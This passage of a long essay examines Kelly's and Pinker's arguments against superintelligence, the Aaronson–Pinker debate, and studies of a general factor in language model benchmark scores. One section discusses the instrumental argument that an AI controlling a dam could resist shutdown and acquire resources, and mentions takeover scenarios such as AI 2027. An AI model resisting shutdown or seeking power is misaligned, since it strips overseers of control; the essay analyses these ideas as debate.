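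Language models have also shown that computers can reproduce some human thinking by an easier method than copying the brain. Kelly argues in *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, on The Technium, that human writing preserves patterns of human reasoning. A grammar book is almost enough for writing a sentence, but a coherent paragraph needs logic, and an essay needs sustained clear thought. A program trained to continue human writing therefore learns some of that reasoning. Kelly thinks language models still lack intuition, continuous learning and disruptive insight. He expects these to require new designs, since he suspects that making the networks larger will bring diminishing returns.

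### A finite limit can be a long way up

Kelly's fourth answer is that, as far as science knows, nothing physical is infinite, including temperature, space, time and speed, so intelligence probably isn't either. He then asks what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence is far above us, and suggests that humans may already have reached it or be only a short distance below.

Few arguments for superintelligence need an infinite scale. A limit can be far above the human level, as in the reply to Hoel about the speed of light, so the question is how far above us it is. To take one of Kelly's own examples, body temperature is about 310 degrees above absolute zero, while the centre of the sun is at roughly 15 million.

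Kelly says that calculators beat people at arithmetic and search engines beat them at memory, so human performance can't be the maximum on those dimensions. It would be a coincidence if a brain that has to fit through the birth canal and run on 25 watts had reached the physical maximum in any other kind of thinking, such as judging character or forming a scientific theory, though people might be near the limit in some. In August 2026, in The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence*, Kelly treated the distance to the physical limit as an open question. He asked whether current language models had come 1 percent or 90 percent of the way to what their chips could physically achieve, and wrote that we could find out with a theory of intelligence.

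Kelly also denied that AI was growing exponentially. In 2017 he found exponential growth only in the resources that went into it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, an advocate of the opposite view, told him that each new level of ability required exponentially more effort. Kelly took this as nearly the reverse of an intelligence explosion. He instead expected a "Cambrian explosion" of new kinds of mind, named after the period when many groups of animals first appeared. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (The Technium, 2025), he repeated that only the inputs were growing exponentially.

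Kurzweil's picture would slow the arrival of superhuman AI without preventing it. If effort keeps growing exponentially and each level takes a fixed multiple of the effort the last one took, AI gains levels at a steady pace and eventually passes people. Kurzweil was still comfortable with his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. In October 2026 Kelly wrote that better designs and training had been halving the computing power needed for a given capability about every eight months, which is an exponential trend in something other than inputs. That trend is in efficiency, and whether ability itself is growing exponentially depends on how one measures it.

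### Thinkism

Kelly's fifth answer is about what a superintelligence could do if one existed. Since 2008 he had used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Researchers have to run experiments, and many of those take months or years because living cells have their own pace. In his view, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

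Simulation can only partly replace experiments. A model runs faster than the thing it represents because it leaves something out, so researchers must check it against reality to find out whether the omissions matter. Without experiments, Kelly writes, "an intelligence can have thoughts but not results." He expects AI to speed up science a great deal, but he rejects the idea that results will be instant.

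In mathematics, thinking alone can produce a result. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with the help of AI. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as rotating a ball keeps its axis in place. Claude's paper constructs an operation that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

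Both problems could be solved without experiments once mathematicians had a good enough idea, which machines helped to supply. So the general statement about thoughts and results is false for mathematics, and probably for other work that people can verify by calculation, including much of theoretical computer science. The proofs are not evidence against Kelly's examples of ageing, cancer and fusion, because progress on those also requires new information about the physical world.

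For those, drug development is a better test, and it mostly supports Kelly. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. A Phase 3 trial is the large study that usually comes before approval. According to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Researchers can't use a better algorithm to learn today what the drug will do to a patient's lungs over the next year.

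Slow experiments limit how soon a given result arrives more than they limit how many results arrive. Suppose a company runs ten trials at a time, each lasting four years, and one in ten succeeds. If AI improved the choice of drugs so that five in ten succeeded, the company would have five times as many new medicines, though each trial would still take four years. Running more trials at once would also produce more medicines, but it would require more money, doctors and volunteers. Very capable AI could therefore make medical progress much faster overall, even if any particular cure still took years.

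Experimenters spent decades working out the shapes of proteins, often taking months or years for each one. AlphaFold learned from their results and can predict the shapes of other proteins in minutes or hours. Kelly is right that it needed the experiments, but once the data existed, computation replaced a great many further experiments. The amount of new data that a problem requires therefore isn't fixed, and a more intelligent researcher may get by with less.

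Kelly also sees thinkism in Good's argument. He says an AI can't make a smarter AI just by thinking about intelligence, because making one also takes data and trial and error. This is plausible, but experiments on AI, unlike experiments on cells, run on computers, so an AI can carry them out itself, many at a time, and faster as hardware and software improve. Large training runs still take weeks or months and can cost $100 million or more. The time and expense could slow an intelligence explosion considerably, but they limit experiments much less than a cell's metabolism does.

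### What Kelly has written since 2023

Kelly ended the 2017 essay by admitting that he could be wrong, since people might discover a universal metric for intelligence or find that intelligence has no limit. He thought the chance of a superhuman AI was above zero and supported work on making AI friendly. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but shouldn't govern city planning.

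His views changed little over the next several years. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (November 2024), he repeated that intelligence is not a ladder and that human minds occupy a tiny spot at the edge of a vast space, and added that none of the many species of AI will think like a human. But the success of neural networks surprised him. According to Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* (2026), he now says that deep learning "worked much better than anyone predicted" and takes this as support for his old view that powerful systems grow from the bottom up.

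By August 2026 Kelly was much less certain that intelligence has many dimensions. *Without a theory of intelligence* is largely a list of things that nobody knows, including how to measure intelligence and whether it is "one dimension or many". In 2017 he had answered "many" and built the rest of his essay on that answer. He now compares AI to steam power before the theory of heat, when engineers spent decades on inefficient machines. They later learned that an engine's power comes from a difference in temperature, not from temperature alone.

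That precedent favours neither side. Physicists found that temperature was a single quantity by which any two objects could be compared, whatever they were made of. But they also found that an object's temperature doesn't determine how much work an engine can get out of it. A theory of intelligence might likewise identify one measurable quantity that matters less than people had supposed. Kelly also allows that there may be no general theory to find, because intelligence, like life, may be too messy for a formula.

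Kelly still rejects the idea of a single dominant machine. In *Swarm Intelligence*, from October 2026, he describes a world fifty years from now in which countless interacting AIs form a kind of atmosphere. Some are about as smart as insects and others are mathematical geniuses, and together they can do things that none could do alone. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) similarly write that the traditional picture of "a single, titanic mind" improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They expect the growth of machine intelligence to be plural, social and entangled with people.

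Kelly wrote in November 2026 that no AI will ever be as smart as all AIs together. This is a weaker objection to superintelligence than the one he made in 2017, because it compares AIs with each other and not with humans. A swarm of AIs could outperform humanity in nearly every domain without a master mind. Whether that would make it a superintelligence depends on whether the swarm counts as an intellect. Kelly calls the swarm a superorganism and expects that no company or government will be able to control it.

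## Steven Pinker: intelligence as mechanism, not substance (2014 to 2026)

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard University, accepts the computational theory of mind, according to which beliefs are a kind of information and thinking is a kind of computation, so a suitable machine could in principle have beliefs and think. He therefore does not share Kelly's doubts about silicon, but he rejects the idea of superintelligence almost as firmly as Kelly did in 2017. He thinks people who expect superintelligence treat intelligence as a substance that minds have in different amounts, when it is a collection of mechanisms that do particular jobs.

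Pinker commented on *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), published on the website Edge, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in an all-powerful AI to superstition about a god. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) granted that a machine could in principle "duplicate and exceed the powers of the human mind", but he thought nobody would ever have enough economic reason to build one. Engineers invented the car without duplicating the horse, and a device that predicts epidemics does not need to attract a mate.

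Pinker set out the case at greater length in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a 2019 chapter that covers much of the same ground, he complains that people imagine intelligence as a potion that animals have a little of, humans have more of, and a computer will have still more of. He instead calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that each contain or acquire knowledge of how to pursue certain goals. People have modules for finding food, making friends and raising children. A computer may have modules for recognising faces and simulating the climate but none for charming mates. Pinker therefore considers it nonsensical to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence.

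Pinker added that thinking of intelligence as a potion leads people to confuse a future AI with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the future from them. A real system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, and no faster than events happen.

Pinker also described the AI systems of 2019 as idiot savants that worked only when training data were plentiful and the task required no stepwise or abstract reasoning. That was a fair description of an image classifier or a Go program. Within a few years, however, language models were doing many tasks they hadn't been specifically trained to do, and by late 2026 AI was producing mathematical proofs that consist almost entirely of stepwise, abstract reasoning.

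### From one definition to many intelligences

The fullest version of the argument dates from June 2022, when people were debating whether larger versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 would lead to AGI. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by Pinker, a reply and Pinker's response. Scott Aaronson, who published the exchange, is a quantum computing theorist who was then about to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety.

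Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Using information means performing computations that reflect how the world works, including its causes and statistical regularities. Attaining a goal usually means balancing several conflicting goals. A goal is neither intelligent nor stupid in itself, so it has to come from outside, from natural selection or an engineer. No physical system can know everything about its world. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future will bring no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

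He illustrated this with basketball. A strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. This shows that judging a strategy requires knowing the goal, but not that every goal requires its own intelligence. A player who knows how to win also knows how to lose, and can quickly learn the college rules. A programmer can make a chess engine play to lose by having it choose the moves it rates lowest. How many intelligences there are depends on how much machinery different goals can share, which Pinker's definition doesn't specify.

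Pinker's wording is close to Legg and Hutter's, but theirs covers a wide range of environments and his covers only one. Pinker wrote that no logician had ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence, which overlooks universal intelligence and its ideal agent AIXI, described by Legg and Hutter fifteen years earlier. But Leike and Hutter later found that the ranking of agents depends on how one weights the environments, which may give his claim some support.

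Pinker also questioned why anyone would want a general machine. He would rather have the best possible driver, translator or protein-folding predictor, and asked who would care whether the best driver was also a good babysitter. Customers did value breadth, at least in office work. The most widely used AI products of the following years were general assistants that translate, write programs and answer medical questions in the same conversation.

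### Constantin's challenge: could *g* go higher?

Pinker had long defended *g*, the general factor in human test scores, and he did not mean *g* when he called general intelligence meaningless. He regards *g* as a sum of many things that make a brain efficient, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals. He wrote that *g* is not a mechanism, and compared it to horsepower, which is a meaningful variable but doesn't explain how cars move.

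In July 2022, Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* relayed a challenge on this point from his friend Sarah Constantin, who had written for his blog. She argued that *g* accounts for much of the variation on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits of the brain, so it might measure something that still makes sense well beyond the highest level yet seen in a human, though not to "godlike infinity".

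Pinker replied that *g* was "completely irrelevant to AI" because it describes differences among people within the narrow human range. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars, or to the total score in a pentathlon. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good suspension and sound systems, and good swimmers may tend to be good at fencing, but neither fact explains how an engine or a body works. Extrapolating to a "supervehicle" or a "superathlete" would not help anyone build one.

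These comparisons support Pinker's argument better than horsepower does. A horse can sustain roughly one horsepower, and the largest ship engines produce more than 100,000, so a measure can extend far beyond its original range without explaining any mechanism. Horsepower can do this because it is a unit of power that means the same for a horse and an engine. A *g* score has no such unit, so anyone extrapolating it to machines would first have to find an absolute quantity behind it.

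For brains, though, Pinker's account is compatible with some of what Constantin suggested. If *g* reflects the amount of neural tissue and the speed of its signals, then a brain with more tissue and faster signals than any human's might well do better than humans at many different tasks.

Pinker also argued that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person. He said that old-fashioned programs could also easily beat people at vocabulary, analogies and geometric puzzles. This overstates how good they were at puzzles, since Thomas Evans's ANALOGY, a well-known program of the 1960s, solved geometric analogies only about as well as a high-school student. But he is right, as are Chilson and Schwitzgebel, that a machine can have a high IQ score without any wider ability.

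He added that it makes no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3, the image generator DALL-E or AlphaGo. He is right about AlphaGo, which can't take an IQ test, but language models can, and researchers have since looked for a general factor in the models' own scores rather than borrowing the human one. Hanania, a political writer, suggested to Pinker in an email discussion that the long fight over *g* had misled people. After defending *g* against poor objections, they might have come to picture intelligence as a real thing on a linear scale across animals and machines.

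### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence. Instead, he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. If the computational theory of mind is true, such an AI could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. If it started with what Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would reach special relativity, which he published a year later, in about nine hours. General relativity took Einstein another ten years and would take the AI under four days.

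Aaronson then added the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all equally fast and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He expected these minds to become the main intellectual force on Earth, leaving the original humans little to do except understand and carry out their ideas. If so, he thought it was fair to call them superintelligence. Whether anyone can build them would then be an engineering question, not a philosophical one. Aaronson didn't expect AI to arrive by copying brains, and he accepted that superintelligence might be millennia away.

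Pinker first replied that nobody was reproducing Einstein's brain. He said AI developers would instead train a network on billions of solved physics problems and hope it absorbed the patterns. Aaronson had already conceded this point about how AI would be built.

His second answer was that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted much of quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he proposed world government as the only way to keep humanity from destroying itself. Pinker doubted that producing such advice in seconds would count as superintelligence. He is right that speed doesn't make bad political judgement good. But the fast Einstein, like the faster mind on Kelly's list, would still outrank the slow one however their abilities were weighted. Aaronson's larger group would also include people whose strengths differed from Einstein's.

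Pinker's third answer was that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster hardly helps. If a theory takes 100 binary digits to write down, there are about 10³⁰ candidates. Checking a billion of them per second would take 40 trillion years. A machine a thousand times faster would still need 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. Scientists succeed by looking in the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, and Pinker said that this depends on the quality of an intelligence, not its speed.

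Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because his AI would be a simulation of Einstein and so would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before it was sped up. The calculation supports him, since Einstein didn't search blindly, which would be hopeless at either speed. Einstein needed about a decade to get from special to general relativity, so a simulation running a thousand times faster would need about four days. Pinker's argument works against people who expect faster chips alone to produce discoveries, but Aaronson's example doesn't depend on that assumption.

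The fourth answer, like Kelly's attack on thinkism, was that thinking faster does not make data arrive faster. If a discovery takes six years of thought and four years of waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster reduces the six years to about two days but leaves the four years unchanged, so the discovery comes only two and a half times as fast. Pinker concluded that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by the same factor. Aaronson had already described his simulated Einstein waiting an "excruciatingly long subjective time" for human physicists to report back.

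The delay varied widely in Einstein's work. In 1915 he could check general relativity immediately against an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades before. The test that made him famous, measuring how the sun bends starlight, needed a solar eclipse and had to wait until May 1919. That wait would have felt like 3,500 years to the fast Einstein. But the fast Einstein would still have had the theory in 1904, and could have used it to decide which experiments were worth doing.

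### Superpowers, square circles and general-purpose computers

In July, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's "superpower", a bundle that includes flight, X-ray vision, cold breath and near-invulnerability. He argued that being able to define the word and recognise a real Superman doesn't mean that some advanced physiology called superpower exists, or that steroids will lead to it because they make athletes faster and stronger. Machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays use different technologies. Pinker thought "superintelligence" was a similar imagined bundle of abilities. He said that it could be defined, like a miracle, a perpetual motion machine or a square circle, without being "coherent in the sense of being physically realizable".

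Aaronson replied that this mixed up two claims, that nobody could recognise superintelligence and that nobody could build it. He calls an idea coherent if we could recognise the thing on seeing it, so a perpetual motion machine is coherent but physically impossible, while a square circle isn't even coherent. He had understood Pinker to be making the first claim, but now Pinker seemed to be making only the second, which is about physical limits. As a test case, Aaronson proposed a mind as far beyond von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. He doubted that the brain was near the physical maximum, partly because the narrow birth canal and small energy supply constrain it, which also counts against Kelly, and partly because algebraic number theory did not help our ancestors survive.

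Pinker did not accept recognition as a test of whether a concept is coherent. By that standard, he wrote, he could say that he would recognise a square circle too, because it would have four equal sides and all its points would be the same distance from the centre. He explained that by calling superintelligence "incoherent" he had meant that it corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world.

Aaronson answered this with the example of the general-purpose computer. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have mocked the idea of one device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, ordering food and doing difficult calculations, because it would have seemed an arbitrary bundle of very different abilities that no single superpower could enable.

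Something close to that was true of the computer. Text, music and pictures can all be stored as numbers, and one machine that follows stored instructions can process any of them. Superman's powers have no such common basis. Yet the two lists look equally arbitrary, so Pinker can't infer from the variety of the abilities that no single mechanism could produce them. Aaronson's example doesn't show that intelligence is like the computer, either. Language models are some evidence that it is, because one training process gave them many intellectual abilities, although physical skills have been much slower to follow.

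Pinker's clarification also fits awkwardly with his 2015 essay. If a machine could in principle exceed the powers of the human mind, one that did so across nearly all domains would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which requires neither omniscience nor omnipotence. Pinker's arguments about Laplace's demon rule out a godlike machine, but not this one. He still has his claim that nobody will have sufficient reason to build it. He returned to that claim in the July exchange with the example of nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which engineers predicted in the 1960s but which we don't have because they would be very difficult to make and of doubtful benefit.

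Aaronson thought that much of this came down to timing. A warning that each of the computer's functions would be hard to achieve would have been good advice to engineers at the start of a century of work, but a poor reason to think they could never succeed. He also asked whether Pinker thought that devices able to do everything important better than people were thousands of years away, or that they would be harmless even if they came this century because they would still be tools. Pinker answered that even one task, such as driving, was proving extremely difficult, and that "everything" would multiply the difficulty.

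### How the claims of 2022 turned out

Pinker wrote in June 2022 that "no one is using GPT-3 to answer their email" or to write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. This was already untrue of emails and articles. The start-up OthersideAI had been working since 2020 on a tool that used GPT-3 to turn bullet points into complete emails, and a company now called Jasper was selling a tool that used GPT-3 to help write blog posts and advertisements. In March 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a legal filing that relied on ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3. The filing cited cases that did not exist, and a judge fined them $5,000. Pinker's distrust of the results was justified, even though people had begun to use the technology in earnest.

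He also doubted that bigger models would avoid the blunders that the researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had found in GPT-3. One of their puzzles asked how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then another. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, points out that GPT-4 could answer this, and that an OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

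Pinker's argument about children has held up better than his engineering forecast. GPT-3 learned from half a trillion words, which he equated to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak quite well after three years. He took this as evidence that human language doesn't work as GPT-3 does, which he treated as a separate question from how capable such systems could become. Their later successes therefore count against the forecast but not against his view of the human mind.

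Pinker wrote that AI appeared to be "years if not decades away" from surpassing people at driving. Aaronson thought that the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, were already close to human drivers in safety, at least as taxis in a carefully mapped city. Waymo later reported that in 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, its cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. So AI took years rather than decades, though only in the cities where Waymo operates. Pinker also said that progress on driving came from engineering aimed at driving and not from an AI with a high IQ, which was largely correct for these cars.

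### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Pinker's argument about the danger of AI doesn't depend on how many intelligences there are. He argues that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and the goals come from elsewhere, so "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People want power and status, he says, because natural selection is competitive and built those motives into primate brains. He thinks people who imagine an AI takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He finds it telling that few technology prophets imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

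The usual reply to Pinker accepts that goals are separate from intelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström and the philosopher Émile Torres both argue that an AI may still seek power as an instrumental goal, a step towards whatever else it is trying to do. In Pinker's own example, an AI is in charge of the water level behind a dam. It can't control the water if its operators switch it off, and it could do so more reliably with more pumps, money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and acquire resources without any love of power. Torres raised the dangers of AI in a critique of Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True, describes this as a difference of opinion and not an error in the book. Commenters in the LessWrong forum discussion *Scott Aaronson and Steven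 Pinker debate AI scaling* were disappointed that Pinker still showed no familiarity with the instrumental argument after years of debate.

Pinker calls scenarios in which an AI floods a town to maintain a water level self-refuting, because they require an AI brilliant enough to rearrange the world and stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request. He argues that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker means are part of intelligence itself. But this conflicts with his claim that goals are separate from intelligence. An intelligent system could understand that its operators want the town to stay dry without sharing that goal, just as a fraudster understands what a victim wants.

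His better defence is that people build technology gradually and test it. He expects engineers to add safeguards to AI, as they did to table saws and cars, and notes that fatal accidents in industry, homes and transport fell by more than 95 percent from their twentieth-century peaks. The instrumental argument gives a reason why an AI, unlike a table saw, might interfere with its safeguards, but it doesn't show that engineers will fail to notice. How worried people should be then depends on how reliably engineers can find out what goals a system has acquired, which neither side can settle by defining intelligence.

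### Pinker's position in 2026

Pinker has kept to his view as the models have improved. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, but stood by his opinion that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous. He restated his argument that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that what it can know depends on observation and experiment.

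Alexander replied that nothing philosophical was needed. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass people. He expected improvement to level off eventually, but saw no good argument that this would happen just below the human level. He added that animals and AI systems also show correlated abilities, so *g* isn't unique to people.

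GPT-6 ranks above GPT-3 under any reasonable weighting of abilities, because it is better at nearly everything. When a model passes people depends more on the weighting, but if models keep improving at everything, the weighting affects when this happens more than whether it does. To dispute this, Pinker would have to name abilities at which models will stop improving, and he can't do that just by pointing out that mechanisms have limits.

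Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker also cited Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice. Robbins's Rand gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism, and asks of Alexander's smarter-than-human machine, "Smarter at what?"

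Pinker had made a related complaint in 2023, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He wrote that people who fear AI begin with a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another". A long chain does lower the odds, but not always by much, so the objection depends on how doubtful each step is. Five steps that are each 80 percent likely, given the ones before, have a 33 percent chance of all being true, which is about Alexander's higher figure.

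On 18 November, five days before his essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, with Pinker listed first among the signatories. It accuses the AI company Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signed text attributes the warning to Anthropic, and the word "superintelligence" appears only in the website's introduction, so a person could sign it while believing that Anthropic will never build such an AI. The other signatories include Torres, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of accelerating technology.

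## A general factor in the scores of language models (2023 to 2026)

Since 2023, researchers have treated AI models as test-takers and looked for a general factor in their scores, much as Spearman did with schoolchildren. They can do this because models differ from each other and testers have given thousands of them the same benchmarks. Pinker called *g* irrelevant to AI because it describes differences among people, but it could also describe differences among models.

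*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for about four-fifths of the variance: comprehension (33 percent), language modelling, or predicting the next piece of a text (31 percent), and reasoning (17 percent). The three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, as expected with so few models, but a second statistical method grouped the tasks similarly.

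Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general one, because the three correlated with each other, at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22. If we treat them as three tests and calculate loadings as Spearman did, comprehension loads at about 1 on a general factor, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.43. These figures are very rough because they come from only 29 models.

The effect of instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, is harder to reconcile with a single capacity. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), whereas a change in one underlying capacity should move both in the same direction. However, instruction tuning trains a model to give answers instead of continuing text, so the lower language modelling scores may only show that developers had trained these models for a different task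 from the one the test measures.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models, removed near-copies and kept 591. The average correlation between scores on the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 they give as usual for people, and a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. They had expected to find several of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy beneath the general factor, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading and writing.

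Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure that it was intelligence. It might instead be achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training data. Training a model on more text gives it more knowledge of every subject, so its scores would rise together even if it was no better at solving new problems. The models in their sample also came long before machines could learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 as efficiently as people.

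They also wanted "artificial general intelligence" to refer to the correlations between a population's scores instead of a level of ability. In this sense, a collection of weak models could show general intelligence if the stronger ones were better at everything. We therefore can't tell from a general factor whether any of the models has reached AGI as most AI researchers use the term.

### What the benchmarks leave out

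In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) repeated the analysis with 156 models and ten standard benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They saw this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Researchers adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine specific mental functions, and gave them to ten models. The models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes, had a correlation of only 0.09 with those averages. Among people, Raven's matrices are one of the best single measures of *g*. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests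 that the general factor in AI scores depends more on the choice of tests than *g* does.

People and models also failed at different parts of the same task. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can't contain one. People mostly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened. The models had a full record of their moves, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the pictures came with a text description that added no information.

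### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses the correlations between benchmarks to give each model one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind this capability index. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. Averaging each model's results would therefore have made a model tested only on hard benchmarks look worse than it was.

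Their method estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using the formula

expected score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and it gives 50 percent when *C* equals *D*. The slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. With a slope of 2, three imaginary models would get these scores:

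| Model | Capability | Benchmark of difficulty 1 | Benchmark of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 3 | 98% | 50% |

Suppose that A took only the first benchmark, C took only the second, and both scored 50 percent. B took both and did much worse on the second, so the second is harder and C is more capable than A. A computer makes these comparisons across the whole data set and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores.

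Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. It compares the index to an IQ test. A highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its field. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

The method assumes that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues admit that this is "of course not the case", but they chose the assumption for simplicity. The formula works fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Its errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a benchmark that uses images, and some of Google's Gemini models doing the reverse.

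The case for a single index also rests on the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, one would expect a bigger difference between the last two figures.

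But agreement of this kind is easy to get when models improve every year. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), an attempt to adjust AI prices for quality, constructs its own capability scale and reports that it has a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index across 504 models and 0.88 with release date across 757. The paper adds that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks", and leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several.

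### Unrelated abilities that improve together

Progress over time can produce a general factor from abilities that have nothing to do with each other. Imagine four models from 2024 and four from 2026, each with a score for coding and one for translation:

| Year | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 4 | 2 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 |
| 2026 | 6 | 6 |
| 2026 | 6 | 8 |
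| 2026 | 8 | 6 |
| 2026 | 8 | 8 |

Coding and translation scores are uncorrelated among models from the same year, but they correlate at 0.8 across all eight models.

The averages for the two years are 3 and 7, each 2 points from the overall average of 5, so the trend contributes a variance of 2² = 4. Each score is also 1 point above or below the average for its year, which contributes a separate variance of 1² = 1. The abilities share only the trend, so their correlation is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If we subtract each year's average from the scores, the trend disappears and the correlation is zero.

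With five abilities of this kind, the first principal component would capture 84 percent of the variance. If we removed the trend, it would capture 20 percent, the minimum for five tests. Psychologists face the same problem with children, who get better at almost everything as they grow, so they compare children of the same age.

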